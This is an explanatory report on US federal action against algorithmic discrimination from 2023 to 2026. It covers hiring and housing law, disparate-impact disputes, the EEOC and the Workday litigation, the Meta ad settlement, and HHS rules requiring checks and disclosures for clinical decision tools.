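# US federal action against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, health care and other fields, 2023 to 2026

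## What the White House asked in 2023, and the law it started from

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system wholly or partly causes unjustified worse treatment or results for people in a protected group, such as one defined by race, sex, age or disability. In the United States, the systems at issue rank job applicants, screen tenants, score borrowers and select patients for extra care. Congress has never passed a general law on the subject. Federal agencies have relied instead on civil rights statutes, most of them decades old, rules for health software, and conditions on the AI that the government itself uses or pays for.

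The Biden administration applied these tools to AI between 2023 and January 2025. The Trump administration has since withdrawn or rewritten much of what a president or an agency can change alone. Employers and hospitals in late 2026 are therefore subject to the same civil rights statutes as in 2023, but with less federal guidance and enforcement.

### The request for information

On 26 May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, asked the public 29 questions about AI. Anyone could respond to its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) until 7 July, in up to ten pages. The request created no legal obligations. OSTP wanted material for a National AI Strategy that the administration was developing, and the questions covered subjects including cyber defence, greenhouse gases and jobs.

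Questions 9 to 13 dealt with equity and civil rights. OSTP asked in question 9 how AI could widen prosperity, education and access to services. Question 10 was about AI's effects on underserved communities and on particular groups, such as minors and people with disabilities. Question 11 was about working with other countries so that AI's harms do not fall hardest on historically underserved populations. Question 13 was about updating existing laws, and its one example was using generative AI to make sexualised content without the subject's consent.

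In Question 12, OSTP asked what "additional considerations or measures" would assure that AI mitigates algorithmic discrimination and advances equal opportunity, giving health and human services, hiring and employment, and transportation as example domains. Some measures already existed. OSTP had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force, in October 2022. The standards agency NIST had issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In February 2023, President Biden had told agencies in Executive Order 14091 to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination.

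The civil society groups that answered mostly wanted these principles to become duties. The privacy group EPIC, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), wrote that voluntary frameworks were not enough, because companies profit from releasing products quickly while other people bear the harm. It asked for minimum testing, regular impact assessments, transparency requirements, limits on data use, and a ban on systems that fail minimum standards of accuracy, safety and nondiscrimination. EPIC also noted that the E-Government Act of 2002 already requires federal agencies to assess privacy risks before they build or buy technology that handles identifiable information. The White House budget office writes the guidance for those assessments, so it could perhaps add AI testing to them without waiting for Congress.

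The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit advocacy group, focused on audits. CDT (2023) wanted standards for each sector and did not want companies to write them alone. As it noted, and as is still the case, academics and civil society groups have the independence to audit a system but often lack the money and capacity, while companies and the firms they hire have access but generally lack independence. CDT also worried that auditors would check for harms that are easy to measure, such as financial loss, and neglect harms to dignity or opportunity.

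The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 organisations, quoted question 12 in its reply. It proposed impact assessments, testing for disparities between groups, and a civil rights office with technical experts in every agency. It also wanted the budget office to make the AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies. The research institute Data & Society made simpler suggestions in its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023). It suggested that a doctor give an opinion on any medical decision and that a hiring manager have the final say over any ranking of candidates. Transportation got less attention and is not among the nine sectors in which the Leadership Conference reported harm from automated systems.

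All four groups favoured regulation before OSTP asked, so their comments are better evidence of what advocates wanted than of what would work. The National AI Strategy seems never to have appeared under that name. Instead, Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in 2024 the budget office issued memo M-24-10, which imposed binding checks on agencies' own AI, roughly as the Leadership Conference had requested. The next document that could be called a national plan was the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the law firm Mayer Brown lists among Trump's AI measures in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025).

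### How a model comes to discriminate

A predictive model can produce worse results for one group even without information about race or sex. Developers train the model on records of past cases, each containing some facts about a person and an outcome. They adjust it until its scores predict the outcome from the facts. Discrimination can enter through the records, the facts or the outcome.

The first source of discrimination is the records a system learns from. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not be sure the model would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon dropped the project. The Leadership Conference describes a similar mechanism in lending, where the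 data come from generations of redlining, lenders' refusal to serve Black neighbourhoods. It cites a review of more than 2 million mortgage applications in which Black applicants were 80 percent more likely to be rejected than similar White applicants. That figure needs some care because the public lending data behind it omit credit scores.

Facts about a person can also stand in for a protected trait. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and that 10 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have a gap of over a year in their employment. If a model rejects everyone with a gap and passes half of the rest, it passes 450 men and 350 women. The women's rate is 78 percent of the men's, just under the 80 percent line in the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data would not change these results, because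 the model never used it, but it would make the disparity harder to find.

The outcome, or target, is the least visible of the three. An employer wants good workers, but no database records directly who is a good worker, so the developer picks a recorded measure such as managers' ratings or length of service. If women at a firm leave sooner because their managers treat them badly, a model that accurately predicts length of service will score women lower. More data will not fix this, because the model is predicting the wrong outcome.

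But employers can also ask a large language model to score résumés without training it on their own hiring records. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues had five of these models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the candidates' apparent race and sex at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain differences in average scores. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, and gave Black men lower ones. At a given cut-off score, these differences amounted to roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired.

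Newer models have since replaced the ones in that audit, so the exact figures are of limited use today. The pattern is still useful because it differs from the Amazon case, in which the bias ran against women, and an employer could not have guessed it without testing. How much a gap of three percentage points matters depends on the selection rates. If an employer selects 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of another, the ratio is 94 percent, which is unlikely to draw attention. If it selects 10 percent and 7 percent, the ratio is 70 percent, well below the four-fifths line.

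### Intent and effect in the law

American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer treats someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. Most of the cases above would be hard to bring as disparate treatment, because nobody intended the model to discriminate. Disparate impact therefore suits algorithmic discrimination better, and the fight over it since 2025 matters a good deal for AI, although the dispute did not begin with AI.

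The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a power company that required high school diplomas and aptitude tests for jobs that did not need them. The Court was interpreting Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. In 1989 a more conservative Court made such cases harder to win. Congress answered in 1991 by writing a test into Title VII itself, which proceeds in three steps:

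1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show business necessity: in the words of the statute, that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

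A plaintiff challenging the model that rejects people with employment gaps would present the two pass rates, 45 percent for men and 35 percent for women, and would not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. The employer would then need evidence that a gap predicts poor work in that job. If the employer had that evidence, the plaintiff might offer a version of the model that ignores gaps and predicts performance equally well.

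Under a 1991 provision, a plaintiff must normally identify the specific practice that does the harm, but may challenge the whole decision process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This helps plaintiffs when no one can tell which input affected an AI model's score. That year Congress also barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer with a skewed model can change the model for everyone but cannot add points for one group.

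President Trump objects that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to hire by race to keep their numbers even, which is itself discrimination. Defenders reply that without it, a pointless requirement could shut out a whole group and nobody would be liable. Much of the disagreement is about step two, where the employer must prove business necessity. An employer with a sound test has little reason to look at anyone's race if it can prove this at reasonable cost, but evening out the numbers may look safer if the proof is expensive or uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department adopted a version of the president's objection in an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News).

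### What a president can change

How much of this a new administration can undo depends on its legal form. A statute such as Title VII stands until Congress amends it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is also binding. An agency issues it under authority from Congress, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and usually has to repeat that procedure to repeal it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, for example, is a statute against discrimination in health care, while the health department's detailed requirements under it are regulations. Guidance only explains how an agency reads the law, and the agency can withdraw it almost immediately. An enforcement policy is a choice about which cases to bring.

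An unlawful employment practice does not become lawful if the EEOC stops bringing disparate-impact cases. A worker who has filed a charge with the EEOC and received a notice of the right to sue can still take the employer to court.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can change guidance and enforcement quickly and set the repeal of regulations in motion, but it cannot amend a statute. These are the orders that matter most for algorithmic discrimination:

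- 30 October 2023: Biden signed order 14110 on AI. Its equity provisions directed the attorney general to coordinate civil rights enforcement among agencies, the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring, and the housing department to do the same for tenant screening. The health department was to help providers comply with nondiscrimination law when they use AI.
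- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked order 14110 on his first day in office, along with order 14091.
- 23 January 2025: In order 14179 Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI leadership.
- 23 April 2025: In order 14281 Trump directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability.
- 11 December 2025: In order 14365 Trump turned to state AI laws.

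Order 14281 does not single out AI and did not change the text of Title VII, but of the five orders it probably did the most to change federal policy on algorithmic discrimination. Trump gave the attorney general and the acting chair of the EEOC 45 days to assess every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on disparate impact, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. All agencies had 90 days to evaluate existing court judgments and injunctions that relied on it. The attorney general was also to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. Karen Ortiz, an administrative judge at the EEOC, told HR Dive that the order was "highly illegal", but an EEOC spokesperson said the agency would comply.

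The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is aimed at the states. In its opening section, Trump singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" and argues that it "may even force AI models to produce false results". The order sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to the states that have them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, and White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress. The order does not declare the Colorado law void, which a president has no power to do.

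The order is still in force, with mixed results so far. The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but it was still not public when the law firm Proskauer later reviewed the deadlines in *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*. The litigation moved faster. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month. It alleged that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

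Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. According to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the narrower version starts on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Litigation over the rest was continuing, and Congress had not passed a law to override state rules.

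The FTC proposed its policy statement and took comments on it until 31 July. The FTC (2026) contends that federal law impliedly overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, the FTC reasons that a company deceives its customers if it quietly alters accurate outputs to even out results between groups and still sells the system as accurate. That seems to leave room for a company to alter outputs if it tells its customers. States have kept legislating, as ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) six months after the order. EPIC, which had asked OSTP for mandatory testing in 2023, was still contesting federal attempts to override state AI laws at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase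 State AI Laws* (2026).

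## Hiring and housing: liability for unequal results

Title VII, a 1964 law, covered hiring software before the EEOC issued guidance on it, but employers had little official help in applying the law to algorithms. The EEOC offered some help, without creating new duties, in a May 2022 document on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and a May 2023 document on Title VII.

In the ADA document, the EEOC warned that employers could break the law in three ways. An employer might fail to offer a reasonable accommodation, such as another format for a blind applicant who cannot play a timed on-screen game. Its software might reject someone who could do the job with an accommodation, such as an applicant whose speech impediment lowers their score on a video tool. Or the software might ask about health before a job offer, which the ADA generally forbids. A vendor's assurance that its product is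 free of bias does not rule out these violations, because vendors usually compare average results for groups defined by race or sex, and a tool can pass every such comparison and still unlawfully screen out a qualified person with an unusual disability.

The EEOC's Title VII document, *Select Issues* (2023), is about disparate impact. The EEOC said that software that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss can be a "selection procedure", like a written test. An employer may be liable even if a vendor designed or runs the tool. The EEOC advised employers to ask vendors whether they had checked for substantially lower selection rates in any group, but added that an employer who relies on a wrong answer could still be liable. An employer could also be liable if it came across a less discriminatory algorithm during development and did not adopt it.

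The full Commission does not vote on documents of this kind, as the law firm Littler noted at the time, so the chair could issue this one alone and a later chair could remove it the same way.

### The four-fifths rule

The rule compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets through. In the EEOC's example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores. Forty-eight of the White applicants (60 percent) and 12 of the Black applicants (30 percent) pass. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.5, which is below 0.8 and so indicates adverse impact under the rule. At least 20 of the Black applicants would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8.

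The rule takes no account of how many people applied, which is a serious weakness for software that screens thousands. Suppose that 5,000 people apply from each of two groups, and that 60 percent of one and 51 percent of the other pass. The ratio is 0.85, so the employer satisfies the rule. But if both groups really had the same chance of passing (55.5 percent, the rate for everyone together), the standard error of the gap, which measures its typical random variation, would be

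√(0.555 × 0.445 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) ≈ 0.0099

or about one percentage point. The actual gap is nine points. Courts have often treated a gap of two or three standard errors as hard to put down to chance, and chance would produce one of nine less than once in a billion billion tries. At the first group's rate, another 450 people in the second group would have passed.

The rule can also flag a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.6, but the rates would have been equal if two more women had passed. The EEOC called the test a rule of thumb and warned employers that satisfying it might not be enough. A vendor's claim that its product meets the four-fifths rule is therefore weak evidence that using the product is lawful.

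An employer whose tool has an adverse impact can still prove business necessity, and the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 set out how to gather the evidence, a process called validation. They recognise three kinds:

- Criterion-related validity: data show that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of how people do the job. This is the natural choice for a model that ranks résumés.
- Content validity: the test is a sample of the work, like a typing test for a typist.
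- Construct validity: the procedure measures a trait that matters for the job, such as leadership.

A model can pass validation and still be biased. If managers' ratings are biased against women, a model trained on those ratings will look valid when the employer checks its scores against the same ratings.

### Cases against employers, vendors and platforms

The EEOC's best-known case involving hiring software began in May 2022, when it sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in 2020. One applicant had applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger person. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.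 News reports called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement, although the alleged rule was a fixed age limit that didn't require AI. The case was about disparate treatment and offers little evidence of how the EEOC would have handled a model whose bias was learned from data rather than programmed.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a much better test. Workday sells recruiting software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He says he had applied more than 100 times to companies that use its tools and been rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

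Title VII names employers and employment agencies, and it was unclear whether a software vendor was either. In April 2024 the EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting Mobley. It argued that he had plausibly alleged that Workday was covered on each of three grounds, as an employment agency, an indirect employer, and an agent of the employers who buy its software. The EEOC took no position on whether the tools discriminated, as Government Executive's *EEOC says HR software company Workday should face bias claims in lawsuit* (2024) noted.

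That July, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory and let the disparate-impact claims proceed. On her reading, a vendor that screens applicants for an employer can itself be liable for the results. She rejected the employment-agency theory and the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim because they share the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

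Much of the argument since then has been about age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Workday relied on those decisions, HR Dive reported, but Lin did not follow them, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the end of the case. Workday did win a dispute over evidence in June, when a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That could matter a good deal, because a plaintiff needs statistics to prove a disparate impact and the vendor often has them. Later that month Lin also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's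 *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

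The second argument seems weak without rejection rates. According to the plaintiffs, employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, so most applications fail with or without AI. The first argument is more serious, because a person the software never scored has no claim about its scores. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Housing falls under a different statute, the Fair Housing Act, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. In June 2022 the department sued Meta and settled the same day. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's software selects which members of that audience see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. The department alleged that this step skewed who saw housing ads by race, sex and other traits. It also objected to Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people who resembled an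 advertiser's customers. Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stopped offering the tool for housing ads and agreed to build a system to correct for skewed delivery.

Meta named the correction the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares the demographic mix of viewers with that of the target audience. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and postal areas. If the two mixes differ, the system changes how strongly the ad competes in later auctions for space on users' screens, then measures again. For example, if women are 50 percent of the target audience but 65 percent of the viewers so far, the variance is 15 percentage points, and the system tries to reduce it.

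Meta had until the end of 2023 to reduce the variance for sex to 10 percent or less on 91.7 percent of covered housing ads, and the variance for estimated race and ethnicity to the same level on 81 percent. An outside reviewer checked the results, and a court oversaw the settlement until its term ended on 27 June 2026. The settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system.

These targets were unusually concrete for a discrimination case, and Meta had to change its algorithm to meet them instead of only compensating people. But they measured the mix of people who saw an ad, not the number, so Meta could in principle have met them by showing the ad less often to the overrepresented group. That would not have helped anyone else find a home.

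### The EEOC stops using disparate impact

The EEOC took its AI documents off its website in January 2025, within days of Trump's return to office. After Trump's April order against disparate-impact liability, it stopped pursuing such cases. In an internal memo in September, it told staff to close the remaining charges based only on disparate impact by the end of that month. The affected workers lost the help of the EEOC's investigators, who can demand an employer's data. This loss matters in AI cases because a rejected applicant normally sees only her own result.

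In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In July its Republican majority voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the annual reports, required since 1966, in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex (Olson and Savage 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Those reports cover people who already have jobs, so they were never much use for checking a screening tool. In October the EEOC voted to drop its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

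### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

By then the EEOC had a legal argument for going further. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked the Justice Department in February whether the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. The department replied on 9 June, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the interpretation is unconstitutional.

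The office argues that the Constitution requires government to treat people equally but not to produce equal results, and bars it from pressuring private parties to discriminate by race. It says nearly every job requirement falls harder on one group or another, so liability for unequal results alone amounts to such pressure. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. To avoid finding the statute unconstitutional, the office reads it narrowly, treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination. It relies on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci* and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a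 similar way.

Three limits on liability follow, and the office considers all of them essential. They correspond roughly to the steps of the statutory test:

- Business necessity becomes easy to show. The practice need only be a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- The plaintiff must show, from the first complaint onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity.
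- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative has less disparate impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. If cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment stands.

On this reading, an employer whose model rejects applicants with employment gaps could probably defend it by arguing that steady employment is a plausible sign of reliability, without evidence that gaps predict poor work.

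The office also criticizes the amount of documentation the Uniform Guidelines require for a validation study. It counts 34 "essential" items for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, including the means and standard deviations of test scores. If an employer omits one without a good reason, the study is incomplete. The office argues that this is far more than the statute requires, and that the expense pushes employers towards balancing their numbers by race. The first complaint has some force, because most small employers could not run such a study without hiring a specialist.

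In a footnote, the office leaves disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute out of its opinion, because age classifications do not get the strict constitutional scrutiny that racial ones do. The group that Lin has allowed in the Workday case is suing over age, so the opinion, even if correct, does not apply to the group's claims.

The office now treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. That position is hard to reconcile with the department's settlement with Meta, which the department does not mention, because one purpose of the Variance Reduction System was to alter the racial balance of an ad's viewers.

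### The former officials' reply

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) sets out the rebuttal's five arguments.

The officials dispute the Justice Department's description of Title VII's original prohibitions as being about motive. Since 1964, they note, the statute has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, and a practice can do that regardless of the employer's intent. They add that the Supreme Court has applied disparate impact for decades without finding that it conflicts with equal protection. The majority in *Ricci* dealt with the tension by limiting when an employer may act on race out of fear of a lawsuit, and no other justice joined the Scalia opinion on which the department relies.

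Third, they object that Congress requires employers to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, whereas the department would presume it. Employers could then adopt many criteria without showing any connection to the job. The officials also dispute the department's constitutional argument, saying the department cites no evidence that the long-standing interpretation pressures employers to hire by race. They add that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which is very different from using a hiring test.

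Finally, the officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether an automated system creates unjustified barriers. They think the opinion would give employers wide freedom to use AI screening tools that nobody has properly tested against job requirements.

The officials seem to have the better reading of the statute on business necessity. Congress passed the 1991 amendments partly to put the burden of proof back on employers, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely undoes that. The constitutional question is more open. The Court declined to answer it in *Ricci*, and *Callais* suggests that the current justices may be more receptive to the department's view than their predecessors were.

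### What happens to the Uniform Guidelines

The federal personnel office acted first. Its interim rule, in effect since 31 July 2026, removes references to the Uniform Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. Agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures, and the rule changes little for private employers, according to the employment law firm NT Lakis.

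The EEOC's own rescission would matter more to them. The agency planned to issue it in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal went to the White House for review in October (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have issued it. A separate plan, which needs public comment first, would end employers' duty to keep validation documents and records of selection results by race, sex and ethnicity. For AI, this plan may be the more damaging of the two, because nobody can calculate selection rates without those records.

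None of this changes Title VII or the Supreme Court decisions that interpret it. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides the executive branch but does not bind courts, so Lin can reject its reasoning, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. Employers may be worse off in one respect, because they still have to prove business necessity but no longer have the recognised method of proving it that the guidelines gave them. Judges may well keep using the same validation principles, in which case an employer that has thrown away its studies will have trouble defending its software.

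## Health care: duties to check tools and disclose how they work

Hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses, and many use software to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one widely used product passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

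The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so the score did not track medical need equally well in both groups.

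To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction by swapping White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The researchers used chronic conditions to measure need, and another measure would give a different number.

The model did not use race as an input. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. By predicting cost accurately, the model therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of equally sick White patients.

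The researchers confirmed this by training models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. They then worked with the developer to try a target that combined health and cost, which removed 84 percent of the bias.

Patients could not have discovered any of this, and a hospital could have done so only if it knew what the score predicted and compared the score with patients' actual health. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two rules relevant to this problem. One requires hospitals and other providers to check the tools they use, and the other required software developers to disclose how predictive tools work.

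### The provider's duty to check

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. HHS applied this ban to clinical tools in section 92.210 of its regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024).

The regulation covers anyone who receives federal financial assistance for a health program, including most hospitals and many insurers. It also covers HHS's own programs and the insurance exchanges. HHS decided at the same time that payments under Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services, count as federal assistance, so the regulation also covers doctors who receive those payments but no other federal money. It generally does not cover companies that only sell software to hospitals.

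HHS used the term "clinical algorithms" in its 2022 draft. It later replaced the term with "patient care decision support tools", which it defined as any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. The definition covers paper flowcharts, formulas, risk calculators and AI models. It excludes tools for billing or scheduling appointments, although Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to them.

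The California Department of Justice (2026) describes software at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Clinics double-booked marginalised patients more often than others. Because of the exclusion, Section 92.210 would probably not have required the hospital to look for the problem.

For the tools it does cover, a provider has three obligations:

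1. It must not discriminate through its use of the tools. This has applied since 5 July 2024.
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This has applied since 1 May 2025.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This also dates from May 2025.

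What counts as reasonable depends on the provider, so a rural clinic can do less than a university hospital and still comply. HHS said it would consider the provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

Suppose a hospital lists the tools its clinicians use and finds a flowchart in the kidney clinic. Following it, staff refer a patient for the transplant waiting list once estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. They calculate this estimate with a 2009 formula that multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients. For a 50-year-old man whose blood contains 3.7 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product, the formula gives 18.0 if he is not Black and 20.8 if he is, so a Black patient has to get sicker before staff refer him.

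Because race is an input, the hospital must try to reduce the risk. The obvious step is to adopt the 2021 version of the formula, which has no race term and gives 19.1 for both men. The national transplant network has barred race-based formulas for its waiting list since 2022, but a local flowchart can still contain an old formula.

The same hospital might find that its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses the patient's age. Removing age would probably be a mistake, since it affects the risk of sepsis, and section 92.210 does not forbid using a protected trait. The hospital could instead count how many sepsis cases the alert misses in each age group, and adjust the threshold or warn staff if the alert does much worse for one group.

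The weak point is that a tool's inputs, not its results, trigger the second and third obligations. The product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it and address the risk of discrimination. If the developer had also removed age and sex, only the general ban would have applied, even if the model still underestimated Black patients' needs. A proxy such as postcode does not clearly trigger the obligations either.

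Large language models are easier to identify as tools that use patient traits such as race, because a model given a patient's full record will usually receive age, sex and often race. These inputs can change its advice. In a study led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, two language models recommended medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case did not mention race but omitted it when the case did, according to the California Department of Justice.

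### The developer's duty to disclose

A hospital often cannot see a tool's inputs or training data. In 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with bias in the software they bought. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was unbiased, and knew little about how it worked because the vendor treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced or increased bias.

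The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, had some power over the vendors through its certification program for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but certain Medicare programs require providers to use certified products. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians used them, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

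In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes these as tools that use relationships learned from training or example data to produce an output that supports a decision. This includes a sepsis model but not the kidney flowchart. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

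For each predictive tool that a developer supplied with its certified software, it had to give users 31 facts, which ONC called source attributes. Many people called the result a model card or compared it to a nutrition label. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), covers basic matters such as who developed and funded the tool, what its output means, whom it is for and when not to use it. About a third of the attributes concern fairness:

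- whether the model uses facts such as race, language, sex or date of birth, and how well the training data represent different groups
- what the developer did to make the output fair and to reduce bias
- which groups were in any outside data used for testing
- how fair the output was when measured, both on data like the training data and on outside data
- how often someone rechecks fairness after installation, what local data show, and how the developer corrects problems.

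Developers also had to analyse each tool they supplied for eight kinds of risk, including unfairness, invalid results and threats to safety or privacy, and take steps to reduce those risks. They had to set policies for how they obtained and used data, and publish a summary of their risk management.

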